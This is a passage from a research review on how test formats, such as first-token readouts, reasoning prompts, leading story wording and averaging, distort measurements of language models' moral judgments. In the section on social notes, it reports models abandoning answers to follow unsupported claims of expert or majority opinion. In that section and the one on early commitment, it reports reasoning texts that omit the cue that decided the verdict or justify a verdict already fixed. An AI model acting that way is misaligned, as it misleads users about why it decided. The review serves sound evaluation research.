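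How researchers ask matters for a similar reason when they want to predict what people think. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 727 Americans on 144 moral scenarios. Researchers often sample many answers from a model and treat their spread as an estimate of how much people disagree. Dillion and colleagues instead asked models to estimate the proportion of people who would give each rating, or the standard deviation of the ratings. Asking directly recovered the range of human responses better than the common methods did. A model may answer "wrong" 99 times out of 100 without predicting that 99% of people would agree, so researchers need to test its answer frequencies and its estimate of public opinion separately.

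### When the first token and the text disagree

First-token probabilities are meant to predict the model's answer, but the rest of the reply can contradict them. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of starting its reply with "A", a 1% chance of starting with "B" and a 90% chance of starting with "I". If we compare only the two labels, A gets 75% of their combined probability. But if 80% of the replies that start with "I" go on to choose B and the rest choose A, the model picks B in 73% of all replies and A in 21%.

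The labels have only 4% of the probability here, so the readout covers very few of the model's likely replies. Forcing the model to begin with a label is a risky fix, because restricting how a reply starts can change the answer. Llama-2 changed most of its answers when Oh and Demberg told it never to start with "I".

Even when the answer labels have a high total probability, the first token may not match the verdict in the full reply. "A" can begin the sentence "A good friend would tell her", which may support either option, and "No" can begin "No, you should go". Huang and colleagues found that the first word is especially misleading in replies to negative questions. Researchers who rely on first tokens, as Wasson and colleagues did in their test of transitivity, can check them by generating full replies to a sample of the questions and comparing the verdicts.

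### What researchers can't read

Many tests of commercial models have to rely on sampling. In 2023, according to *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, neither Anthropic's claude-v1.3 nor OpenAI's GPT-4 gave researchers direct access to token probabilities. Hu and Levy left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their experiments for the same reason. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI also removed the option to get the log-probability of any chosen token from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Anyone who can run an open model can read all its probabilities, but results from open models with a few billion parameters may not hold for the much larger systems most people use.

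Reasoning creates a different problem, which full access does not solve. A first-token readout taken right after the question records the model's leaning before it has written any reasoning. If the model reasons first, the probability of a verdict *a* depends on every reasoning text *r* it might write:

P(*a* | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) P(*a* | *x*, *r*), summed over all reasoning texts *r*

A readout after one of these texts gives only the last factor, the probability of a verdict given that text. If the text ends with the conclusion that Ethan did nothing wrong, the probability of that verdict will usually be close to 1, even if half of the other texts the model could have written would end with the opposite verdict. To find the model's overall leaning, the researcher has to return to sampling, generating many reasoning texts and averaging their verdicts.

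## How does reasoning before the answer change the verdict?

Experiments with moral questions show that reasoning before answering often changes a model's answer. It can weaken a bias towards "no", but it can also make a model more likely to follow an unsupported claim about what other people think. It is much harder to establish whether the reasoning text describes what decided the verdict.

### What a reasoning text might do

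If a model reasons about Ethan and the spider before it answers, it may work through steps that a one-word answer leaves no room for, such as noting that "something wrong" refers to Ethan's conduct, so "no" clears him. The reasoning may also change which considerations decide the case, for instance by raising the point that Ethan could have looked in the box. Or the model may have settled on "no" from the start and then write a paragraph about good intentions to justify it.

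| Role of the text | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| Supplies working steps | Format affects the answer less, but the model's underlying leaning stays the same |
| Changes the deciding considerations | The leaning itself moves, in ratings and free text too |
| Justifies a fixed verdict | The model gives the same verdict without the text, or when someone cuts it short or alters it |

The same reasoning text can do more than one of these things. To tell them apart, a researcher can interrupt the model at several points and make it answer. If the immediate answer matches the final one in 95% of cases, the text changed few verdicts. But forcing an immediate one-word answer also changes the format, so a difference may come from that and not from new considerations. As a second test, the researcher could leave the story alone, change the reasoning to say that Ethan knew about the spider, and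 see whether the model now condemns him. If it does, the verdict depends on what the text says, though an unstated influence could still have shaped the original text.

Most experiments compare answers given with and without reasoning. Some change the prompt. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), for example, compares a prompt that asks only for a moral label with one that asks for reasoning and then a label. Others use the models' built-in "thinking" setting, as *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) does with seven models on healthcare decisions. Changing the setting keeps the wording of the question the same, while a new prompt may affect the answer through its wording as well as through the reasoning.

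MoralCoT, from 2022, is an early example of the prompting approach. It led a model through questions about a rule's purpose and who would be harmed before asking whether breaking the rule was acceptable. Because the researchers chose the questions, the method tested guided reasoning, and a model reasoning without that guidance might consider other things.

Morris found that models did much better on Moral Scenarios when they gave a verdict on each scenario before picking an answer letter. This is the clearest sign that reasoning can supply intermediate steps.

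### Less pull towards "no"

Huang ran his flip pairs on several models with and without reasoning. The table gives the overall contrast *b*, the pulls of word and position, which add up to *b* apart from rounding, and verdict attachment (the tendency to affirm).

| Model and reasoning setting | *b* | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
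| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, off | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, high | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.22 |

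Reasoning before the answer reduced the largest biases most. On questions that Huang could compare directly, *b* moved towards zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. The Sonnet 4.5 figure is less certain than it looks, because he had fewer complete, readable sets of its answers than he had planned.

Reasoning reduced some biases more than others. In Sonnet 4.6, the position pull almost disappeared, but the word pull remained. In GPT-5.6-Luna, the hidden tendency to affirm fell by almost half, but an ordinary flip test would not show this because the overall contrast hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini's bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort.

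For Opus 5, the evidence suggests that reasoning made its answers reflect its views more accurately, rather than changing those views. Under maximum reasoning, its stance, which Huang measured through graded ratings, moved by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1, while its yes/no bias nearly disappeared. Its yes/no answers came to match its existing leaning, which fits the idea of reasoning as working steps.

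Reasoning can also make a model more decisive without changing its leaning. In one open model, reasoning halved *s*, so verdicts followed the stance more closely. Suppose a model with no wording bias leans slightly towards an act, with a stance of 0.2. If *s* falls from 0.30 to 0.15, the share of verdicts in favour rises from 66% to 79%. A researcher who saw only the verdicts might conclude that reasoning had made the model approve of the act more strongly.

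### Requested and actual reasoning

A "low effort" setting may produce no reasoning. At low effort, Huang found no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls to Sonnet 4.6, 99.1% of calls to Sonnet 5 and 60.5% of calls to GPT-5.6-Luna. When he gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens, the median call used seven. At the maximum setting, the median was 656.

Researchers who report only the reasoning setting, and not how often the model actually reasoned, can wrongly conclude that reasoning has no effect. If reasoning reduces a bias by 0.30 whenever it occurs, but the model reasons in only 3.5% of calls, the average reduction is about 0.01. Sonnet 4.6's contrast was −0.27 with reasoning off and −0.29 at low effort, but this comparison shows almost nothing about reasoning because the model mostly answered immediately in both conditions.

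When a model decides for itself when to reason, reporting only how much it reasoned can mislead. If it reasons mainly about close cases, and close cases show the largest biases, the calls with reasoning will look more biased even if reasoning helps. Testers can avoid this by comparing two reasoning settings on the same questions. They also need the token counts to check whether the amount of reasoning actually differed between the settings.

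*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five frontier models with thinking mode on and off, which also raises the question of whether the mode means the same thing across companies. Huang's counts suggest it doesn't, since the "low" setting produced no reasoning in nearly all calls to one company's models and in three fifths of calls to another's.

### Reasons before and after a choice

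The reasons a model gives before choosing differ from those it gives afterwards. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 versions of the self-driving car dilemma, with groups of one to five people who varied in gender, age, social status and fitness. Half of the cases had groups of unequal size. The researchers prompted the model either to think step by step and then decide, or to decide and then give its reasoning.

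The researchers read about 100 responses and drew up a list of 16 rationales. Eight are consequentialist, meaning they concern outcomes, such as saving the most lives, preserving the most years of life or saving people with dependents. The other eight are deontological, meaning they concern duties, rights and fairness, such as treating everyone equally, protecting the vulnerable, following the law or picking at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash then identified the rationales in each response. On a sample, its labels matched human labels fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1.

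The balance of rationales runs from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist), and earlier rationales count more, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If a response puts the number of lives first, then equality, then the law, its balance is

(1 − 1/2 − 1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 0.09

It counts as slightly consequentialist, although two of its three rationales are deontological.

| Average across models | Reasons first | Choice first |
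|---|---|---|
| Balance of rationales, all cases | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Balance in cases about age | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Balance in cases about gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Balance in cases about social status | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Balance in cases about fitness | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Larger group saved (%) | 79.2 | 64.1 |

When models reasoned before answering, their rationales were less about outcomes, yet they saved the larger group more often. These results are compatible because the balance covers all 640 cases, while the last row covers only the 320 with unequal groups. A concern for equality can also favor the larger group, because five lives that each count equally outweigh one. Models whose rationales appealed to equality more often also saved the larger group more often.

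The 15-point rise is hard to explain if the text only justifies a fixed verdict, because moving the justification would then leave the choices unchanged. But the instruction to think step by step might have encouraged counting even without the text that followed. Much of the rise could also come from the models becoming more decisive, without giving numbers more weight. In Huang's model, halving *s* doubles the log odds of a verdict, which would raise 64.1% to about 76%. This estimate is rough because it treats many models and cases as one.

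Samway and colleagues also found that a model's rationales were generally better at predicting how often it saved the larger group when it gave them before the choice than when it gave them afterward. They take this as a sign that prior reasoning reflects the decision more faithfully than a later explanation, but acknowledge that they can't establish causality. They calculated these correlations across models, so a model that usually mentions numbers and usually saves more people would contribute to the correlation even if its reasons in a particular case had nothing to do with its choice.

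An explanation that a model gives after a forced choice is therefore a poor substitute for reasoning before it. Someone who read only the later explanations would think these models weigh outcomes considerably more heavily than their reasoning before the answer suggests.

### When reasoning lets a hint in

Brief reasoning can also make a verdict easier to manipulate. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models 2,000 two-option moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark. They added notes claiming, without explanation, that experts or most respondents had chosen a certain option. The models either answered immediately or first wrote one or two sentences of reasoning. The reasoning prompt included an instruction to ignore "any irrelevant social noise".

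Models followed the strongest notes more often when they reasoned before answering. When a model's original answer matched the benchmark and the note opposed that answer, the model abandoned it 37.1% of the time without reasoning and 50.7% with reasoning. When the original answer did not match the benchmark, the model switched to the note's answer 36.8% of the time without reasoning and 51.0% with reasoning.

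Kim and Flanigan's data only weakly support their conclusion that models can't tell helpful pressure from harmful pressure on moral questions. Before any note was added, the models matched the benchmark on only 50.3% of the balanced questions, and even GPT-4o scored 48.6%. If answers agree with the labels no more often than chance, the labels can't separate good changes from bad ones, and any model would switch about equally often in both directions. GPT-4o's low score may come from a fault in how the questions were adapted. The increase in switching doesn't depend on the labels, though, because both rates rose by about 14 points.

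How much of that increase is conformity depends on the starting answers. If those came from the prompt without reasoning, reasoning alone could have caused some of the switches. Notes that agreed with the first answer would allow a check, because a model that switches after such a note isn't conforming to it. In a smaller test with notes citing experts, GPT-4o switched away from answers that matched the note 10% of the time without reasoning, 32% with brief reasoning and 56% when it could reason at length.

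Kim and Flanigan had GPT-4o-mini classify 500 reasoning texts from cases where a model had given in to a misleading note. It judged that on moral questions, the note had affected the reasoning itself in 81.6% of texts. In another 16.0%, the reasoning supported the original answer, but the model gave the one in the note. On factual questions, these shares were 62.8% and 34.8%.

When the answer contradicts the reasoning, the stated reasons clearly did not determine it. More often, the reasoning supports the answer but omits a cue that influenced it, which is harder to detect. In one case, after seeing a note about what most respondents chose, a model wrote that staying up late to help your boss is "commonly accepted in professional settings". That reads like an observation about working life, and a reader who saw only the reasoning wouldn't know about the note. Earlier studies that Kim and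 Flanigan cite also found reasoning that failed to mention cues affecting the answer.

### Has the model already decided?

If reasoning only justifies a fixed verdict, the verdict may appear early in the text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for this in 9,819 reasoning texts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote about Reddit conflicts. They counted an early commitment when a model took a side in the first third of its analysis, before it had considered both parties fairly. They excluded any opening summary, because models often start by retelling the story.

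| Model | Early commitment (%) | Serious check of the verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1 | 21.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.4 | 14.0 |
| All texts | 58.3 | 28.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts, and its labels for early commitment matched those of human annotators in 87% of 99 texts. Its input included the final verdict, which could have made earlier remarks look more committed than they were. The human annotators saw only the first third of each text, so the agreement suggests that hindsight was not a major problem.

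The last column of the table counts reconsiderations that could plausibly have changed the verdict. Weaker reconsiderations were twice as common, appearing in 57.1% of texts. QwQ-32B often wrote phrases such as "but wait" without seriously testing its conclusion, so a long, hesitant text is poor evidence that the model might have changed its verdict. The figures for checking are less reliable than those for early commitment, because the paper's main text reports some form of checking in 45.8% of texts, while its appendix reports 85.6%.

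Early commitment is consistent with a model using its reasoning to justify a verdict it has already reached, but doesn't prove it, since a sensible judge may also see at once who is to blame in an easy case. The figures don't show how often a model later reversed its early view. A late verdict doesn't prove that the question was open until then either, because the model may have leaned strongly one way before it wrote the first word. Interrupting the reasoning would address both points.

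Another approach compares the quality of a model's reasons with its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classifies the justifications of 13 models by stage of moral development, from self-interest up to abstract principle. Some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage actions. All of them also reasoned far more uniformly across dilemmas than people do, as we would expect if they had learned how moral argument sounds. The mismatch between justifications and actions is weak evidence at most, because a principled argument can sometimes support an action that looks self-interested.

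Asking a model to reason before it answers changes many of its moral choices, so the reasoning text can affect the verdict. But the text isn't a reliable record of how the model decided, since it can contradict the answer or obscure where a consideration came from.

### Do smaller models gain more?

Either result is plausible, because reasoning can remove one auxiliary demand on a model and add another. A small model may need working steps more than a large one, because it can do less before its first word. But it also has to write those steps, and its mistakes can accumulate. If a verdict depends on five steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes all five correctly 59% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time.

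Samway and colleagues compared six ordinary models with similar ones trained to reason at length. All six reasoning models saved the larger group more often than their counterparts. The rate rose from 58% to 87% for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and from 74% to 99% for the one with 70 billion. The small model gained more in percentage points (29 against 25), but the large one gained more than twice as much in log odds (about 3.5 against 1.6). The ordinary models also reasoned before choosing, in response to the prompt, so the study compares trained reasoning with prompted reasoning, not with an immediate answer. The higher rates also don't show that the reasoning models judged more accurately.

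The conformity study gives an uneven picture too. The table shows how often four Llama models abandoned a matching answer under the strongest notes.

| Model | Without reasoning (%) | With brief reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.4 | 31.3 |

Within one model family, reasoning made the smallest model much easier to sway, while the second smallest changed the least. Outside this family, reasoning made GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B harder to sway, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B easier. Size alone doesn't predict whether reasoning makes a model easier or harder to sway.

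Among the Claude models, reasoning removed about 43% of Haiku 4.5's yes/no contrast and 87% of Opus 5's. Since Haiku is the lighter model, this hints that stronger models make better use of reasoning. Mistral-7B's small gain from considering several stakeholders hinted at the same thing. But Haiku had a limited reasoning budget while Opus ran at its maximum, and the two models belong to different generations, so the difference may not be due to model strength.

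These results don't support the idea that reasoning closes the gap between small and large models on moral questions. They don't rule it out either, because none of the studies measured moral accuracy with and without reasoning across several sizes of the same model.

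## When does a test format make a model look more morally able than it is?

A test format can inflate a model's score in several ways. A model that tends to give the same answer may score well because that answer matches the key. The story may include statements of which details matter morally, or the model may have read the dilemma and the usual discussion of it in training. In some tests, the model only has to rate moral arguments that are supplied to it. Some researchers also average unstable answers, which can make them look orderly. Researchers have measured only some of these effects, and often several at once without separating them.

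### A bias that matches the answer key

A model that always answers "wrong" scores 70% on a test where 70% of the acts are wrong. If the test had equal numbers of wrong and fine acts, the model would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

A bias is harder to notice in a model that also has some moral discernment. The table adds two invented models that tell wrong acts from fine ones equally well, but one condemns acts on less evidence. The figures come from signal detection theory, which treats a model's impression of wrongness as a noisy signal and assumes the model condemns an act when that signal passes a cut-off.

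| Invented model | Wrong acts condemned (%) | Fine acts cleared (%) | Score if 70% of acts are wrong | Score if 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "wrong" | 100 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| Discerning, unbiased | 75 | 75 | 75% | 75% |
| Equally discerning, quick to condemn | 95 | 38 | 78% | 67% |

The unbalanced test, which contains mostly wrong acts, ranks the model that is quick to condemn above the unbiased one, even though both are equally good at telling wrong acts from fine ones. The balanced test reverses the order, so it somewhat understates the ability of the model that is quick to condemn. Reporting the scores for wrong acts and fine acts separately avoids both errors, because comparing the two scores reveals the bias.

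A test that balances "wrong" and "fine" answers can still inflate a model's score if the model's bias concerns something else. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested strongly favored the altruistic option only when it meant changing nothing. A test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers would still inflate their scores if the right choice always meant changing nothing. Wasson and colleagues cite a similar finding from research on survey questions, where models appeared to have certain traits until researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. The models' answers were then uniformly distributed.

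A model can also gain marks for repeating popular mistakes when the answer key records popular opinion. Snoswell and colleagues find that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. The system would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and get full marks for them.

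### Stories that point to what matters

The story about Ethan and the spider is a few sentences long, and nearly every detail affects the verdict. A friend describing the same afternoon might also mention the rain, the price of the puppy and the shopkeeper's phone call, and might never use the word "mistake". You would have to work out that the phone call matters because it may explain how the wrong animal got into the box.

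Kilov and colleagues use the term "pre-highlighting" for the way a test author picks out the morally relevant details for the reader. Test authors leave out background details, choose verbs such as "steal" that already suggest a verdict, and often end with a question that makes it clear there is a dilemma. Readers also assume, as they would in conversation, that whatever the author mentions is relevant. A model that reasons well about moral considerations may therefore do well on such stories even if it is poor at noticing those considerations.

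To test this, Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five tasks:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a case
- dividing 100 points of importance among them
- explaining why each one matters
- combining the reasons into a judgment
- saying what further information would help

Six models and 22 non-philosophers did these tasks for 12 cases from published research. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and judged which did better on each task.

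They turned these comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. If two systems have scores β₁ and β₂, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₁ − β₂)])

The lay people's answers have a score of zero, so a model with a score of 0.33 should win 58% of its comparisons with them.

On the published cases, four of the six models beat the lay people at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any task. For a second experiment, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language, and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers. Where the difference from the lay answers was statistically significant, the table converts the scores for identifying features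 into expected wins against those answers.

| Model | Wins on published cases (%) | Wins on new cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the new cases, Claude and Gemini also did significantly worse than the lay people at judging how important each feature was. No model differed significantly from the lay people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. We would expect this if the relevant features had already been picked out for the models in the published cases. The losses were modest, though, as judges would still prefer Claude's answer about two times in five.

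The experiment can't show how much of the change came from pre-highlighting, because the new cases were also unfamiliar, so the models could not have learned them in training. Scores are also relative to the lay answers, so a model's score could fall because those answers improved. Different people wrote the lay answers in the two experiments, and the researchers used only the best of several for each case, so just 12 answers set the zero point in each experiment.

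The philosophers' answers, which the researchers also hand-picked, did not significantly beat the lay answers on any of the five tasks, which is another reason for caution. Selection may have made the lay answers unusually good, or the judges may not have recognized expertise. A cleaner experiment would give the same models two versions of each new case, one with the relevant features highlighted and one with them buried. The difference in scores would measure how much highlighting inflates them.

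The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may notice more. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human and appear to have the perceptual abilities it requires. It suggests readers check this by giving a leading model a favorite philosophical hypothetical or a personal dilemma. But someone who describes a dilemma has usually already picked out what matters, so this check, like the published cases, does little to test whether the model would notice it unprompted.

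### Dilemmas the model has met before

A model that has read hundreds of discussions of the trolley problem can give a good answer by repeating them. This is the facsimile problem, and Freire and colleagues explain that it is hard to tell such repetition from reasoning.

It is fine for a model to learn from other people's discussions, since people learn much of their morality that way too. But its score is inflated if it can't apply what it learned to a case where the familiar answer is wrong. Kilov and colleagues cite earlier work by Albrecht and colleagues in which models reached "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets but made moral errors that people rarely make. Simple rewording that preserved the moral content could also reverse the models' verdicts. The models may have learned patterns of words instead of moral considerations, although sensitivity to format could also explain some of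 the reversals.

Haas and colleagues propose adversarial questions that models have not seen and whose expected answers are hard to guess. One example, according to UAB Reporter, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also propose asking each question in several wordings and formats, and writing questions with details that can be swapped, some morally relevant and others not.

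Applied to Ethan, interchangeable details would separate three kinds of model that agree on the original story.

| Version of the story | Repeats the familiar verdict | Follows surface details | Follows moral considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clears Ethan | Clears Ethan | Clears Ethan |
| The gift is for a Tuesday | Clears Ethan | Condemns Ethan | Clears Ethan |
| Ethan knows about the spider | Clears Ethan | Clears Ethan | Condemns Ethan |

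The model that repeats the familiar verdict would get full marks on a test with only the first two versions, because its mistake appears only when a relevant detail changes.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model identifies the same moral features in a story when morally irrelevant details change. The method generates stories across many kinds of moral concern and social setting, then compares pairs of answers by a fixed procedure, so it doesn't rely on a second model whose own moral competence is unproven. Stability alone would still be weak evidence of competence, because a model that listed "harm, honesty and fairness" for every story would be perfectly stable.

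Libert and colleagues combine irrelevant changes with relevant ones in their workplace dilemmas. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak, but it has been told to wait for a legal review. The researchers raise the possible harm in five steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. A model may switch from waiting to intervening as the harm increases, but it should not switch back.

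A model that always waited would pass that test. It would also meet two of the researchers' other conditions, since it would give the same verdict in every wording and be fully decisive. It would fail only their last condition, which applies when everyone affected and everyone in authority favors the same option. In one such version, a manager gives permission to intervene, so waiting is clearly worse. Without that condition, the researchers could mistake a fixed habit for principled judgment.

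None of the nine models expressed a coherent policy across all three dilemmas, and success on one did not predict success on another. These results give reason to distrust high scores on familiar moral questions, but they don't show how much familiarity raised those scores. Measuring that would require comparing familiar and new dilemmas of equal difficulty in the same format.

### Recognizing an argument or making one

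Psychologists had a similar choice of formats long before they tested language models. Lawrence Kohlberg interviewed people about dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and assigned them to a stage of moral development based on their reasons. His former student James Rest replaced the interview with a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, in which people rate and rank the importance of listed considerations for each dilemma.

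People generally look more advanced on Rest's questionnaire, which only requires them to recognize a good argument, than in the interview, which requires them to produce one. We would expect this if recognizing a good argument is easier than thinking of one. The difference can't be stated as a demand gap, because the tests use different units. The interview assigns each person a stage, while the questionnaire's main score is the share of a person's rankings that goes to principled considerations.

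The difference could mean that the interview hides moral understanding in people who can't easily put it into words, or that the questionnaire inflates the scores of people who like impressive phrases. To guard against the second possibility, Rest included some statements that sound lofty but mean nothing. Someone who ranks these highly is probably choosing statements by how they sound.

Researchers have since given recognition tests to language models. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) used Rest's questionnaire. *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* used Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test, which is also based on Kohlberg's stages. Lind's test has one dilemma about a doctor and one about two workers who break the law, with 12 statements for each.

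Lind wanted to measure competence separately from opinion, so his test gives people arguments on both sides of an issue and checks whether they rate them consistently by quality. This exposes people who approve of whatever supports their own view. But a program that gave high ratings to any argument containing words such as "rights" or "principle" might also look consistent, since it would treat both sides the same way. A language model has been trained on enough moral philosophy to learn which phrases sound advanced, so a high score on a test that asks it to recognize good arguments is weak evidence that it would weigh the considerations in those arguments in a real decision.

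Asking models to write their own arguments would not necessarily solve this, because composing an argument is easy for a modern chat model, though hard for many people. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that some models wrote high-stage justifications for low-stage actions, so their own words can also make them look too advanced. A writing task is a stricter test only if the scoring can distinguish a relevant argument from a merely sophisticated one. A related objection applies to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, where models write their own lists of considerations but may earn credit for breadth.

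According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the dominant approach is to adapt psychological tests made for people, and different tests lead to different conclusions about what models can do. A direct comparison would give the same models the same dilemmas in two formats, then check which format's scores better predict the models' choices in new cases.

### A tidy ranking from untidy choices

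Averaging many answers is a standard way to remove noise, but it can create a pattern that none of the answers had. Wasson and colleagues' test of transitivity is the best example from moral research.

Suppose a model judges that swerving to run over a squirrel is worse than cheating at cards, that cheating at cards is worse than canceling a blind date after seeing the woman, and that canceling the date is worse than running over the squirrel. No scale of wrongness could produce this cycle, because running over the squirrel would have to rank both above and below canceling the date.

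Wasson and colleagues looked for such cycles among violations of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They had one short story per principle at each of six levels of severity. At each level they paired every story with every other, making 21 pairs, and showed each pair to five models in both orders. This produced 60 sets of 21 choices.

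They applied three tests of increasing interest to anyone who wants to attribute values to a model.

| Test | What a set of choices must satisfy | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ranking | One ranking predicts every choice with a probability of at least 0.5 | 36 of 60 |
| Firm ranking | One ranking predicts every choice with a probability of at least 0.9 | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | The probabilities could come from drawing at random among several rankings | 13 of 60 |

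The models passed the weak test far more often than chance would predict. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of 21 choices are free of cycles, so a model that chose at random from each pair would pass 0.24% of the time. But most of the rankings were not firm. GPT-5.2 produced six of the eight sets that passed the firm test. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the weak test in 9 of its 12 sets and the firm test in none.

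The mixture test allows for a model that has several rankings and uses a different one each time. For any three acts A, B and C, the probabilities must satisfy

P(A worse than B) + P(B worse than C) − P(A worse than C) ≤ 1

Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so the left side is never more than 1 for a single ranking, and a mixture of rankings can't raise it above 1. For seven acts, this condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the researchers checked the probabilities against all 5,040 rankings.

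Reversing the order of each pair changed the outcome in 87% of comparisons, and Grok's choices at the fourth level of severity are an extreme case. In one order, it ranked running over the squirrel as the worst of the seven acts. In the other, it ranked the canceled blind date as the worst and running over the squirrel second from the bottom, with coming home after curfew and holding a bake sale for a rival team both judged worse than running over the squirrel.

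Yet when the results were averaged over both orders and all six levels, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. An invented example shows how averaging can produce such a ranking.

| Order shown | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Cycle |
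| Reversed | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Cycle in the opposite direction |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A, then B, then C |

Neither set of choices fits any ranking or mixture of rankings, but their average passes both tests. Averaging tends to pull probabilities towards the middle, where the mixture test is easy to pass. With three acts, any probabilities between one third and two thirds pass. Even a model that always chose the first option would pass after averaging, because each pair would average 0.5.

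The averaged rankings in the study may still contain real information. Earlier research had asked people to rate how wrong each story was. Averaged by principle, those ratings put physical care first, followed by sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority and loyalty. The averaged rankings of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash match this order, except that liberty and emotional care change places. Such a close match would be surprising if the rankings were only an artifact of averaging. Averaging may have canceled the effects of position and left the models' judgments of how bad each story was.

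Even so, the average does not support the claim that models value physical care more than loyalty. Human raters judged the physical-care story worse than the loyalty story at every level of severity. A model could reproduce that order by judging each story on its own facts, without ranking principles in general. Wasson and colleagues also caution that severity may affect the rankings. Averaging here may inflate a claim about the models' values even if their judgments of the stories are sound.

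Averaging over the two orders within each level, but not across levels, would help separate these explanations because it would cancel a simple preference for the first or second option without mixing different stories. The researchers have published all 60 sets of probabilities, so others can run this check without testing the models again.

### Could the one-number answer hide a ranking?

The instability may come from the format, because Wasson and colleagues asked for only a number and turned reasoning off in every model. In Huang's experiments, reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of position in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Wasson and colleagues could not include Claude because it does not provide token probabilities.

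The problem probably didn't come from the first token misrepresenting what the models would have answered. The numbers 1 and 2 together had at least 98% of the probability on average in every model, so the models would nearly always have replied with one of them. They might still have chosen differently if they had been free to explain or reason.

Some evidence from other research supports the objection that test format may affect the results. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave substantially different and even opposite answers when asked for brief open-ended replies instead of multiple-choice ones. RIET Lab tested 12 frontier models on applying a moral principle to a situation, and its follow-up experiments suggest that output format and task framing caused a large share of the low scores. Neither finding concerns transitivity, so they make the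 objection plausible but don't confirm it.

The figure of 87% can also make the models look less stable than they are. A ranking of seven acts changes if just one close pair changes places. If a model gives one act a 0.52 probability of being the worse of two, a position effect of three percentage points is enough to reverse that choice. DeepSeek's many weak rankings probably include such near ties. The share of the 21 pairwise choices that reversed would be more informative. However, near ties can't explain Grok's almost complete reversal, and GPT-5.2 gave consistent results in both orders at three of the six levels using the same one-number format.

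In the same data, the one-number answer may therefore hide rankings and the averaging may exaggerate them. Wasson and colleagues suggest repeating the test with full written answers and with reasoning turned on. If each model then gave the same ranking in both orders at a given level of severity, the original format was probably hiding that ranking. If the rankings still changed with the order, the averaged ranking would be a poor guide to any particular choice the model makes.

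## Which demands are extraneous to moral competence, and which are part of it?

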